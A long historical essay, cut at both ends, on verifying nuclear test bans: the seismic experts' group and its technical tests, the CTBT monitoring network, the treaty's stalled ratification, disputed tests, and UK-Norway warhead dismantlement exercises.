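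Scientists from 21 member states attended at least one of the first four sessions. They came from both superpowers, most of the Warsaw Pact, and non-aligned countries such as India, Egypt and Nigeria. Six other countries, including Finland and Norway, took part by invitation. The Soviet Union and Britain missed the first session, in August 1976, and Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country there. The others joined within a year. More than 50 countries took part over the group's twenty years.

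The group met for about four weeks a year. Most international bodies rotate their chairmen, but this one had only two, both Swedish. Ulf Ericsson served until he died in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him. The Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary throughout. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), published by the London research organisation VERTIC, calls the group "the only ongoing multilateral dialogue on disarmament issues" during the Cold War. This exaggerates, because the same conference was also discussing chemical weapons.

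### From readings to recordings

The group published its first design in March 1978. It called for more than 50 stations, where analysts would read the seismograms and report when each wave arrived, how large it was and its main frequency. The stations would send these readings, called Level I data, over the telecommunication system that weather services use. International data centres would then calculate where and when each event happened. The stations would send Level II data, mainly the recordings, only on request for events of particular interest.

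Slow communications forced this division. A telex line of the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second. The recording from a seismometer that took 20 measurements a second and stored each as 16 bits would have filled four such lines. But a country that received only Level I data had to trust the station's own analyst, because it could not check his reading of a wave without the recording.

According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, the Soviet Union and its allies preferred to move in small steps. All three writers worked at NORSAR, which was by then a Norwegian research institute as well as an array. The group could adopt reports, formats and procedures only unanimously, so the other members could not overrule the cautious ones.

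The Soviet position changed in July 1986, about a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The Soviet ambassador, Victor Israelyan, suggested to the conference that digital recordings and better ways of sending them would make the system much more effective. Soviet experts, who had stayed away from technical workshops outside Geneva for many years, began to attend them, and several visited NORSAR in May 1987. In March 1989 the group issued a revised design that used ten years of advances in computing and communications.

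### Three technical tests

The group tested its designs in many small trials and three worldwide ones, called GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3 (Group of Scientific Experts Technical Test).

| Test | Dates | Countries | Seismic stations | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| GSETT-2 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra |
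| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | 60 at the end | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary at the end | Arlington |

In GSETT-1 the stations exchanged only Level I readings. The test revealed that they needed better equipment and more standardisation.

In GSETT-2, participants also sent stretches of recording. North and Stead report in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that the test showed email was better than telex. The main problem was having four data centres. Each calculated its own list of events, and they took turns merging the four lists into one. This was so complex that the group decided a single centre would be better.

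The software was also inadequate for association, the matching of waves at different stations to one event. Older programs started from a trial location and searched for combinations of arrivals that fitted it. In 1989 NORSAR's scientists developed generalized beamforming, which covers the region or the whole globe with a grid of points. Suppose P-waves from one point take five minutes to reach station A and eight minutes to reach station B. If A detects a wave at 12:05 and B detects one at 12:08, both fit an event at that point at 12:00. The program continuously adds up such matches for every point and declares an event when the total reaches a set level.

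GSETT-3 was close to a full rehearsal of the monitoring system. Its primary stations sent recordings continuously, and the data centre used them to find events. The centre then requested recordings from auxiliary stations to locate those events more accurately. This saved money on communications, because most stations sent data only on request. In 1994 the group planned for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, but the network still had fewer than 58 primary stations when the test ended.

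### From the Center for Seismic Studies to the prototype data centre

The United States offered to host the single data centre, and the group accepted. The offer built on ARPA's Center for Seismic Studies in Arlington. Norway already had a high-speed link to the Center, set up in the 1980s for joint research (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996). The facility became the prototype International Data Centre, and a contractor, SAIC, developed its software with ARPA money.

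In May 1993 two analysts at the centre worked two days a week on data from northern Europe. Coverage became global in February 1994, and on 1 January 1995 a team of 9 to 12 analysts began producing a bulletin for every day of the year, each within 48 hours of the day's end. By the time the test ended, the bulletins contained 99,212 events, an average of 53 a day.

North and Stead's log of the project records several failures:

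- In October 1994 a magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the Kuril Islands revealed that the association program could not handle the load. The centre replaced it with one based on generalized beamforming in March 1996.
- In May 1995 the database failed for five days, and the centre published no bulletins for 8 to 14 May, the only gap in more than five years. When the database failed again for four days in 1997, analysts still produced a bulletin for every day.
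- The centre had no surface-wave magnitudes until May 1995, so until then analysts could not apply the Ms:mb method of telling explosions from earthquakes.

Automatic processing never became good enough to work alone. As late as 2000, analysts rejected about half of the events that the software identified and added by hand about a tenth of the events in the final bulletin. In 1996 the centre had two teams analyse the same data independently, and they disagreed mainly about the smallest events, near the limit of what the network could detect. In another experiment that year, using much more data from the auxiliary stations improved the results only slightly.

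The prototype had about 50 full-time staff, and Ringdal and his co-authors put its cost at about $30 million a year, nearly twice ARPA's whole seismic research budget in 1987. According to the National Research Council, the Defense Department's treaty-monitoring budget for fiscal 1997 included $20.3 million for developing data centre systems, compared with $8.8 million for outside research. Visitors from more than 30 countries helped develop, run or evaluate the centre. Its readings also helped earthquake researchers by sharply increasing the number of events with magnitudes in the US Geological Survey's catalogue.

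### The treaty's monitoring system

In December 1993 the Geneva conference agreed on a mandate to negotiate a complete test ban and decided that the talks would take the group's work into account. The negotiators drew heavily on that work and on group members who served in their delegations. The CTBT's seismic network has the two tiers that the group was testing, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The total of 170 is the upper end of the range Penney proposed in 1958 for land-based posts, although he wanted about ten seismometers at each.

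The treaty also includes three technologies that the group had not been allowed to study. The whole system is called the International Monitoring System.

| Technology | What it detects | Planned facilities | First data at the prototype centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves in the ground | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | 1993 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 stations | 1995 |
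| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 stations | 1995 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | 1996 |

Sound travels very far in the oceans, so a few hydroacoustic stations can cover them. Some of these stations are seismometers on islands, which record the sound when it reaches the shore. Infrasound stations detect explosions in the atmosphere, and the prototype centre also used them for rocket launches. Unlike seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations, radionuclide stations can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, because they may collect radioactive material that only a nuclear explosion would have produced. Gases such as xenon are especially useful because they can leak from an underground test that traps all the solid debris.

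The group had worked only on seismology, so the other networks were less well prepared. In *Monitoring a CTBT*, Ringdal (1996) called seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies. The first infrasound array built for the treaty, in Canada, began sending data to the prototype centre only in December 1999, more than three years after the treaty opened for signature. Engineers had little data for tuning the infrasound software and few signals from known sources. Dahlman writes that infrasound and the detection of radioactive gases were both "in their infancy" when diplomats negotiated the treaty. But he adds that the seismic system served as a template for the others, which could use the same data centre and communications.

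On 20 February 2000 the International Data Centre in Vienna took over the daily bulletins from Arlington. The United States gave it the software in stages until 2002. The centre uses measures such as surface-wave magnitude (Ms) and body-wave magnitude (mb) to screen out events that look natural, but member states decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

The treaty plans for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, 337 facilities in all. By November 2021 the CTBTO had certified 303 of the 337. The Seismological Society of America counted only stations, and reported that 307 of the 321 were collecting data in September 2025.

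### What the group added to national programmes

The members' governments paid for almost all of the group's work. The United States funded the prototype data centre, many communication links and NORESS, a Norwegian array of 25 instruments within a circle three kilometres across. Other countries copied NORESS. A single array of this kind can estimate an event's position from the direction of the waves and the time between their arrivals. The United States could have developed all of this for its own use, and its national data centre at AFTAC did adopt the prototype's software.

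However, other governments had little reason to accept an American system as the basis of a treaty. The WWSSN had supplied identical instruments, but only outside the Soviet bloc. The group gave other governments a say in designing the monitoring system. In 1984, at one of the worst points of the late Cold War, Soviet and American centres processed the same readings, and the group unanimously adopted its report on the system. For the 1991 test, the group agreed on a common format for exchanging recordings, and the treaty's message format developed from it.

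Dahlman argues that belonging to an official conference also helped scientists obtain money at home, because it made governments more willing to send experts and invest in stations and tests. In 1985 Norway, which was not a member of the conference, chartered a plane to bring the conference's delegates to see NORESS, and 84 people from 41 countries attended the workshop. Norway also contributed more than 100 technical papers to the work.

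Members also credit personal trust. Console recalls that the American seismologist Donald Springer invited all the experts to a reception at his hotel once every session. Ringdal and his co-authors write that the trust built up over the years made most questions about GSETT-3 easy to settle. These recollections come from people who devoted much of their careers to the group. Despite these friendships, the Soviet government did not allow the exchange of recordings before 1986. When it changed its mind, its scientists were already working with their foreign colleagues and knew the system in detail.

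The negotiations became possible because the Cold War had ended and the United States and Russia had stopped testing, not because of the group's work. But when the talks opened in 1994, the prototype was already producing trial bulletins, and before they were half over it was producing one for every day. The negotiators could therefore see how the seismic network performed while they wrote the treaty. In 1958, by contrast, experts had designed a system from the records of one contained explosion, and new data soon undermined it. Many members of the group later worked for the CTBTO or on its technical committee.

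In 2017 VERTIC asked researchers, diplomats and officials at two workshops whether a similar group could study the verification of nuclear disarmament. Participants thought it could usefully do research while politics was unfavourable, but VERTIC warned that it would have to deal with many kinds of materials, equipment and facilities, some highly sensitive. The seismologists had mostly exchanged recordings of earthquakes, which reveal little about anyone's weapons. Even these can become a political problem, as in 2020, when new Russian regulations stopped an array on the Kola Peninsula from sending its recordings to NORSAR, 28 years after the two sides built it together.

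## Whether good verification science won ratification of the test ban treaty

When the CTBT opened for signature on 24 September 1996, seismologists had been preparing its monitoring system for twenty years, and a prototype data centre was already publishing daily bulletins. Although few treaties have had so much research behind them, the CTBT is still not in force thirty years later.

### The 44 states

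The treaty takes effect only after the 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. Its drafters used International Atomic Energy Agency data to list the states that had nuclear weapons or might be able to build them. According to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a short guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 35 of the 44 have ratified it, including Britain and France.

| Position | States |
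|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Israel, Iran |
| Ratified, then withdrew the ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, Pakistan, North Korea |

Any one of the nine can keep the treaty from entering into force. Tonga signed and ratified in July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but this did not change the treaty's legal status because Tonga is not one of the states whose ratification is required.

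The Geneva conference that negotiated the treaty worked by consensus. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, recounts that the talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity, and that the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote on 10 September. India had blocked agreement in Geneva for reasons that better seismometers would not have addressed. It objected that the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for disarmament, and that the treaty could not enter into force unless India ratified it.

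The delay also weakens verification. The stations already send data to Vienna, but member states cannot use the treaty's procedures for settling disputed cases, including on-site inspection, until the treaty enters into force.

### The Senate vote of 13 October 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the US Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it for two years. When Democrats pressed for action in the autumn of 1999, the Republican leaders offered a vote within days. According to Salon's *Nuclear spanking* (1999), Democrats did everything they could to delay the vote once they knew they could not get the required two-thirds majority. Leading senators of both parties worked on a deal to postpone it, most likely until 2001, but the deal collapsed on the day of the vote. USIS's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive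 Test Ban Treaty* (1999) gives the result as 48 in favour and 51 against, with one Democrat voting "present", which left supporters 19 votes short of the 67 they needed.

Seismologists could have answered only one of the opponents' main arguments, that monitors would miss very small tests. Newspapers reported during the debate that the CIA did not think it could monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. In a floor speech reproduced on govinfo, one supporting senator called verification "reasonably effective" and argued that, on a balance of risks, the United States would be much better off with the treaty because the country already had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons.

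Other doubts concerned American weapons. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was relying on the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which used computer simulations and laboratory experiments, to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that the programme was going well but that they could not guarantee its success. Even flawless monitoring would not have addressed this concern. If anything, a treaty that was easy to enforce would have made it harder for the United States to resume testing quietly.

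The timing of the vote also mattered. Senator John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty as written, fought to avoid a vote because of the message outright rejection could send to other countries. Salon reported that many saw the vote as a deliberate embarrassment of Clinton, who had almost no relationship left with Republican leaders. *Senate-Test Ban Vote*, a Voice of America dispatch (Swan, 1999), describes the preceding days as "partisan squabbling" over both the treaty's merits and the schedule.

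Some opponents also distrusted treaties of this sort. They asked what would happen after a violation, since detecting a test does not oblige anyone to punish it. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had long supported arms control, voted against the treaty partly because he thought an ineffective agreement would damage confidence in arms control generally.

It's hard to know how many senators would have voted differently if monitoring had been better. All but one of the 45 Democrats voted for the treaty, and all but four of the other 55 senators voted against it. A dispute about seismic thresholds would not normally divide people so neatly by party. The split doesn't prove that either side was insincere, because the parties also differed in how much they trusted foreign governments and how much risk they would accept. But four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had endorsed the treaty,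 as Vice President Gore pointed out in International Information Programs' *Text* (1999), and they evidently persuaded few Republicans.

After the vote, Senate Republicans wanted the United States to continue its own moratorium on testing, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). A moratorium leaves the country with the same worry about secret foreign tests and fewer ways to investigate them, but it lets a president resume testing at any time. The treaty would have required six months' notice and a claim that supreme national interests were at stake. Senators who preferred the moratorium were therefore choosing freedom of action over better monitoring, a coherent position that seismology cannot refute. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, which takes the supporters' side, lists the loss of the treaty's inspection provisions among the harmful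 consequences of the vote.

### The Academies' answers of 2002 and 2012

In 2002 a National Academies committee examined both technical objections. It found that monitors could detect and identify explosions of 1 kt or more with high confidence in every environment, if nobody tried to hide them. The treaty's monitoring system, once completed, could do so down to about 0.1 kt in hard rock anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America. The committee also concluded that a state could not be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than 1 or 2 kt, well below the 10 kt that experts had agreed on in 1988.

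A second committee reported in 2012 that seismic monitoring had improved substantially in the decade since the first report, and that the treaty network could detect tamped explosions well below 1 kt worldwide. The committee also considered what a country could gain by cheating. It judged that Russia and China were unlikely to deploy new kinds of strategic weapon outside the range of their past tests without several multi-kiloton explosions, and that monitors would probably detect those even if the tester tried to muffle them. Both committees thought that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without testing if it kept paying for the work.

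These findings assumed a completed network and well-funded American intelligence, and the conclusion about the stockpile depended on annual funding from Congress. The two reports still dealt directly with the technical arguments of 1999, but the Senate never voted on the treaty again. Democrats took control of the Senate in 2001 and left the treaty with the Foreign Relations Committee. President Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification but did not bring the treaty to a vote.

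The Stockpile Stewardship Program has also held up better than its critics feared. A senior official of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, said there was "no technical need" to resume explosive testing. He was quoted in a report from NNSS, the Nevada site where the United States used to test. The NNSA runs the programme and had an interest in saying this, although it would also have had an interest in claiming that its weapons needed tests.

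### Six tests in North Korea

The monitoring system's first real events were the nuclear tests of North Korea, which has never signed the treaty. The table below lists the body-wave magnitudes that the CTBTO's data centre assigned to the six explosions. The last column gives a rough yield for each, using the published formula for the old Soviet site in Kazakhstan, Y = 10^((m − 4.45)/0.75).

| Date | Magnitude (mb) | Yield if the rock behaved as in Kazakhstan |
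|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | About 0.3 kt |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | About 1 kt |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | About 4 kt |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.9 | About 4 kt |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | About 7 kt |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | About 160 kt |

Nobody has calibrated the North Korean site with explosions of known yield, and analysts who allow for the depth of the later tests have published higher yield estimates for several of them. But the first test, in 2006, was almost certainly below the 1 kt that the system was designed to detect, and the unfinished network detected it. A treaty station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon after that test, and one in Japan did after the 2013 test. Stations found none after the 2009 test, so the evidence that it was nuclear was seismic.

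This is a good record for detection, but North Korea's tests were easy to identify because the country announced them, carried them all out at one site and apparently made no effort to muffle them. A government that had signed the treaty and wanted to cheat would behave differently.

### Cavities, tiny explosions and the meaning of zero

Sceptics can cite the CTBTO's own figures. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant's Elena Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that engineers designed the system to detect explosions of 1,000 tons of TNT equivalent anywhere in the world, and that it can now detect 500 tons. That is higher than the 2002 report's 100 tons because it applies to the whole globe, not only the well-instrumented northern continents. Floyd also said that the system could never register explosions of near-zero yield, because it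 was not built for that. This was more candid than the CTBTO (2025) statement issued in his name a year earlier, which said the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet".

Decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle its seismic waves, could hide a larger test. In a cavity that muffled the waves about 70 times, as STERLING's did, a 35 kt explosion would produce the same signal at distant stations as a tamped one at the 500-ton threshold (70 × 0.5 = 35). But this cavity would have to be about 90 times as large as STERLING's, and VELA's engineers never managed to build even one for 100 tons. Stations close to a known test site can also detect events much smaller than the global threshold. The 2002 committee's limit of 1 or 2 kt takes such obstacles into account, so it is a better guide than 35 kt.

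For explosions of a few tons or less, however, governments may not agree on what the treaty bans. It prohibits any nuclear weapon test explosion but, as the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), it does not define an explosion. The United States takes the ban to mean zero yield. It allows itself "subcritical" experiments, in which chemical explosives squeeze plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Lewis said that Russia and China may think they can have small chain reactions as long as the explosion is not too big. If so, a Russian or Chinese scientist could carry out an experiment that American officials would call a violation, and no seismic station would detect it.

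Defenders of the treaty reply that such experiments are of little use to a weapon designer. The 2012 committee's finding about multi-kiloton tests supports them, but only for new types of strategic weapon. Small experiments might still help an experienced nuclear power check the safety or ageing of old warheads, and a sceptic can fairly object if only one side has this help. The argument has hardly changed since Paul Nitze made it in 1962, although the detection limit has fallen several-fold.

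Seismology cannot close this gap, but inspectors and agreed measurements at the test sites might narrow it. Both require the suspected state's cooperation, and the treaty's provisions for them cannot take effect until the same 44 states have ratified it.

American researchers are still working on detecting muffled explosions. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) links a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to secret tests China is allegedly conducting. The experimenters added radioactive tracers to the explosive and recorded the blast with seismometers, accelerometers and electromagnetic and infrasound sensors, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026). The experiment is apparently one of a series comparing tamped, partly decoupled and fully decoupled explosions in the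 same tunnel complex, much as VELA compared SALMON with STERLING.

### Russia's withdrawal and the American threat to test

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Its stated reason was parity with the United States, which had never ratified and had said during Trump's first term that it would not try to. Russian officials promised not to test unless the United States did. The reason had nothing to do with verification, and Russia stayed in the monitoring system. It put the last of its 32 facilities into service in December 2023. Floyd said that the facilities still send their data to Vienna.

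On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis". He said that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were testing and that he did not want his country to be the only one that did not. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts*, a Defense News article, that specialists agreed other nations would follow if the United States returned to full tests, giving them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. By mid-November 2026 no major nuclear power had openly resumed explosive tests. Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that month that Russia would respond proportionately to anyone who did, and that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out the possibility (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

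### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the charges "outright lies".

The same day, the CTBTO (2026) replied that its system had detected no event on the date in question consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. A few days later, a Chinese ambassador in Vienna quoted the reply in China's defence, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026).

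On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the American government's evidence. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nor test site, about 450 miles (720 km) away, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but a single explosion. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of NORSAR agreed that the ratios of different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and only one station had recorded it, so he could neither confirm nor deny a test and thought a natural event was still possible.

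The same day, the CTBTO said its station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that it could not determine their cause from this data alone. That is weaker than the denial of 6 February, which China had quoted. The positions the CTBTO published for the two events are about 59 km apart, which fits poorly with Yeaw's single explosion. This does not refute him, because a lone station locates an event largely from the direction of the waves, and at 720 km an error of five degrees shifts the position by more than 60 km.

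The magnitude leaves just as much room. At Lop Nor a tamped 1 kt explosion has an average magnitude of about 4.3. If magnitude there grows with yield as it does in Kazakhstan, a tamped explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of

log Y = (2.75 − 4.3) / 0.75 = −2.07

or about 9 tons. A cavity takes 1.5 to 1.85 units off the magnitude. Adding these back gives

log Y = (2.75 + 1.5 − 4.3) / 0.75 = −0.07

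log Y = (2.75 + 1.85 − 4.3) / 0.75 = 0.4

or between roughly 0.9 and 2.5 kt. A partly effective cavity would give something in between. The record therefore fits the American story, but it also fits a chemical blast of a few tons and, on Dando's reading, a small earthquake.

The 2020 event was too small for seismologists to settle the matter by comparing several stations' records, as they had with the Kara Sea tremor of 1997. If the CTBT had been in force, treaty members could have asked China for an explanation and requested an inspection. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna centre for disarmament studies, pointed out that the CTBTO cannot take the matter further without these procedures, and that the passage of time would make that harder anyway. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish foreign policy institute, found that no other government or intelligence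 service had confirmed the charge, although it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts.

The American government may have other evidence that it has not released, but it released more than it usually did in the 1980s. It named the date, the station and the magnitude. The station belongs to the treaty's own network, so any signatory can examine the recording. The administration opposes the CTBT but relied on the treaty's data to make its case, which it has used to argue for testing rather than ratification. Yeaw later said that the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

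### Neither sufficient nor, strictly, necessary

Good verification science was not enough to secure ratification. By 2012 research had resolved most of the technical objections to the treaty, but over the next fourteen years none of the main hold-outs ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification. These countries' known reasons concern disarmament, parity, stockpiles and domestic politics.

Whether good verification science was necessary depends on the commitment. Governments have brought treaties with little or no verification into force, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, when they thought the weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union and the United States also stopped testing unilaterally, in 1990 and 1992, before the test ban treaty's monitoring network existed. But a permanent legal ban on something that weapon designers valued was harder to accept, and American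 governments had refused one for decades, partly because of concerns about verification. The negotiators of 1994 to 1996 probably could not have agreed on the CTBT without a credible monitoring plan, though this cannot be tested. Many of the 35 listed states that ratified have no means of their own for monitoring distant test sites.

Verification science has worked since 1996, even though the treaty it was meant to serve has not entered into force. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). Most of the decline is due to testing moratoria and the end of the Cold War, but the monitoring network made it unlikely that anyone could secretly break a moratorium with a militarily important test. Civilians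 also use the network's data for tsunami warnings and earthquake research, which gives governments a reason to pay for the stations whatever happens to the treaty.

The CTBTO cannot yet carry out inspections, but it keeps practising them. In November 2026 it brought about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russians, and about 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia to investigate an imaginary nuclear test. It was the third such exercise, after those in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. One team played the inspectors and another the inspected state.

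The United States and China may adopt some of these methods without waiting for the 44 ratifications. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Lianhe Zaobao's *中美据报私下探讨核武问题 消息指双方下月继续跟进* reported in the autumn of 2026 that American officials had begun to bring up new checks in private talks with China. Experts have suggested placing seismometers in or around the test sites and radiation detectors at the sites themselves, and all five of the long-established nuclear powers might accept the same measures to avoid singling out Beijing. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* adds that the Chinese side first suggested visits to each other's nuclear facilities and that the Americans would be open to including test sites. The discussions are informal and preliminary, and China still refuses any talks that could limit its arsenal.

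## Verifying warhead dismantlement without a treaty, 1996 to 2026

No treaty has yet required a government to dismantle nuclear warheads under foreign inspection. The treaties between Washington and Moscow mainly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can count. A warhead fits in a truck, and its owner will not let foreigners look inside it. Inspectors at a dismantling plant would have to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead, then follow its parts until workers had stored the plutonium, without learning the warhead's design.

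This secrecy is also a legal duty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) bars the five nuclear powers it recognises from helping others to make nuclear weapons, and bars its other members from seeking that help. If a Norwegian inspector learned the design of a British warhead, both countries could be in breach. Article VI of the treaty also commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament, so states without nuclear weapons have a claim to take part in verifying it.

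Scientists have worked on two ways to test whether a closed container holds a warhead. In an attribute test, inspectors check whether the object inside has properties they would expect of any warhead, such as the right kind of plutonium. In a template test, they compare its radiation with that of a warhead they already accept as genuine. Raw measurements from either test would reveal secrets, so the instrument needs an information barrier, a device that lets inspectors see only the result the parties agreed to share.

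*The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), a critique of British verification research, traces American work on verifying dismantlement to Project CLOUD GAP, which ran from 1963 to 1967. The project's final study, Field Test 34, examined whether inspectors could tell that plutonium or uranium from a supposed dismantling had come from a weapon. The researchers concluded that the host would almost certainly have to disclose something about the weapon's design, and they took seriously the risk that the host might tamper with the inspectors' equipment.

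### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, began a joint project on plutonium from dismantled weapons. Both countries had more of this plutonium than they needed for their shrinking arsenals. The IAEA was to confirm that the surplus never went back into weapons, but its inspectors come from many countries and could not be allowed to learn the plutonium's shape or exact composition.

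Engineers built a prototype instrument with an information barrier for the project and demonstrated it at Los Alamos in June 1999. In a design for such a system by MacArthur et al. (2001), one detector records gamma rays and another counts neutrons. A computer uses these readings to determine whether plutonium is present, the ratio of its isotopes, its mass, and whether it is metallic. It compares each result with an unclassified threshold, and the inspectors see only green and red lights.

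The mass test depends on the isotope test. Atoms of plutonium-240 split spontaneously and release neutrons in bunches, so the rate of bunches indicates how much plutonium-240 the container holds. If it holds 0.25 kg of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show 15 times as much plutonium-239, it holds about 0.25 + 3.75 = 4 kg of plutonium in total. If the agreed minimum were 3 kg, the inspectors would see only a green light.

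The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, and neither the United States nor Russia ever placed any plutonium under the system. Even if they had, the IAEA's checks would have started only after dismantlement, so the agency would have known that a container held weapons-type plutonium but not whether the plutonium came from a warhead. From 1993 to 2013, under a separate agreement, Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from its weapons into fuel for American power reactors, and the United States monitored the dilution. American utilities wanted the fuel, so the agreement did not depend only on an interest in disarmament.

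### Britain and Norway begin with one bomb

At the 2005 NPT review conference, Britain offered to work on verification with any interested member without nuclear weapons. Norway took up the offer, and the UK-Norway Initiative began in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two governments' joint report to the next review conference, lists four Norwegian laboratories among the partners: the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority and NORSAR, which had begun as an array for detecting nuclear tests. The British scientists came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. VERTIC, a London research organisation, helped set up the exchange and then acted as an independent observer.

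The British Ministry of Defence and the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs oversaw the work. The British money came from the Ministry of Defence's arms control verification programme, which according to Plant had £2.2 million in 2010–11 and £2.1 million the year after. The programme also paid for Britain's joint research with the United States, a much larger effort that had begun in 2000. Britain and the United States may share secret nuclear information under a 1958 agreement, but Britain and Norway may not.

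The partners explored two subjects, managed access and information barriers. Managed access lets inspectors into a sensitive site under rules that protect its secrets. In a presentation on the collaboration, Hoibraten (2011) explained that the partners started with dismantling a single warhead because they considered it the easiest task.

### Torland and Luvania

For their exercises, the partners invented a nuclear power, the Kingdom of Torland, and a state without nuclear weapons, the Republic of Luvania. Torland had declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and had invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, reversing their real roles partly to avoid leaking British secrets and partly so that each side would see the other's problems. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium.

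The British inspectors visited the mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 to familiarise themselves with it, and returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling, which took several days. NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) includes photographs of the main steps. Each morning the inspectors handed over their phones and watches, passed through a metal detector and notionally changed into clothes that Torland supplied. They wrote on numbered notepads, which their hosts collected and read before the inspectors left. They could look at the bomb's outer casing but had to stay away while workers opened it.

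The inspectors had to maintain a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where the plutonium core (here the cobalt) was. Before work began, they swept the rooms with radiation monitors to check for a hidden second source and sealed the places through which someone might remove material. Torland supplied the seals and could have swapped them overnight, so the inspectors glued glitter onto each one in a random pattern that would be hard to copy, and photographed it. Later they switched back and forth between that photograph and a new one, so that any difference would appear to jump.

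After each stage the hosts measured the container that supposedly held the core, using an information barrier that gave a green or red light. The inspectors checked every other container with ordinary radiation detectors before it left the building. If the light was green and the other containers were empty, the core had to be in the container the hosts had measured.

The exercise also revealed practical weaknesses:

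- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors could not seal the vehicles to their satisfaction.
- Torland had covered some tools that its workers needed for the dismantling. The inspectors could not seal these, and a cover might have hidden a shielded container.
- Inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements without supervision.
- Torland found that pieces of information that were harmless separately could become sensitive when an inspector put them together.

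In December 2010 the partners held a three-day exercise at one of AWE's sites in Britain, this time with the British playing Torland and the Norwegians playing Luvania. Several of the Norwegians had experience with chemical weapons treaty inspections or nuclear safeguards. The planners wanted to see how far security could interfere with an inspection, so they told the hosts to put security first, act as if they had never dealt with inspectors, and volunteer nothing. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* describes how the exercise went.

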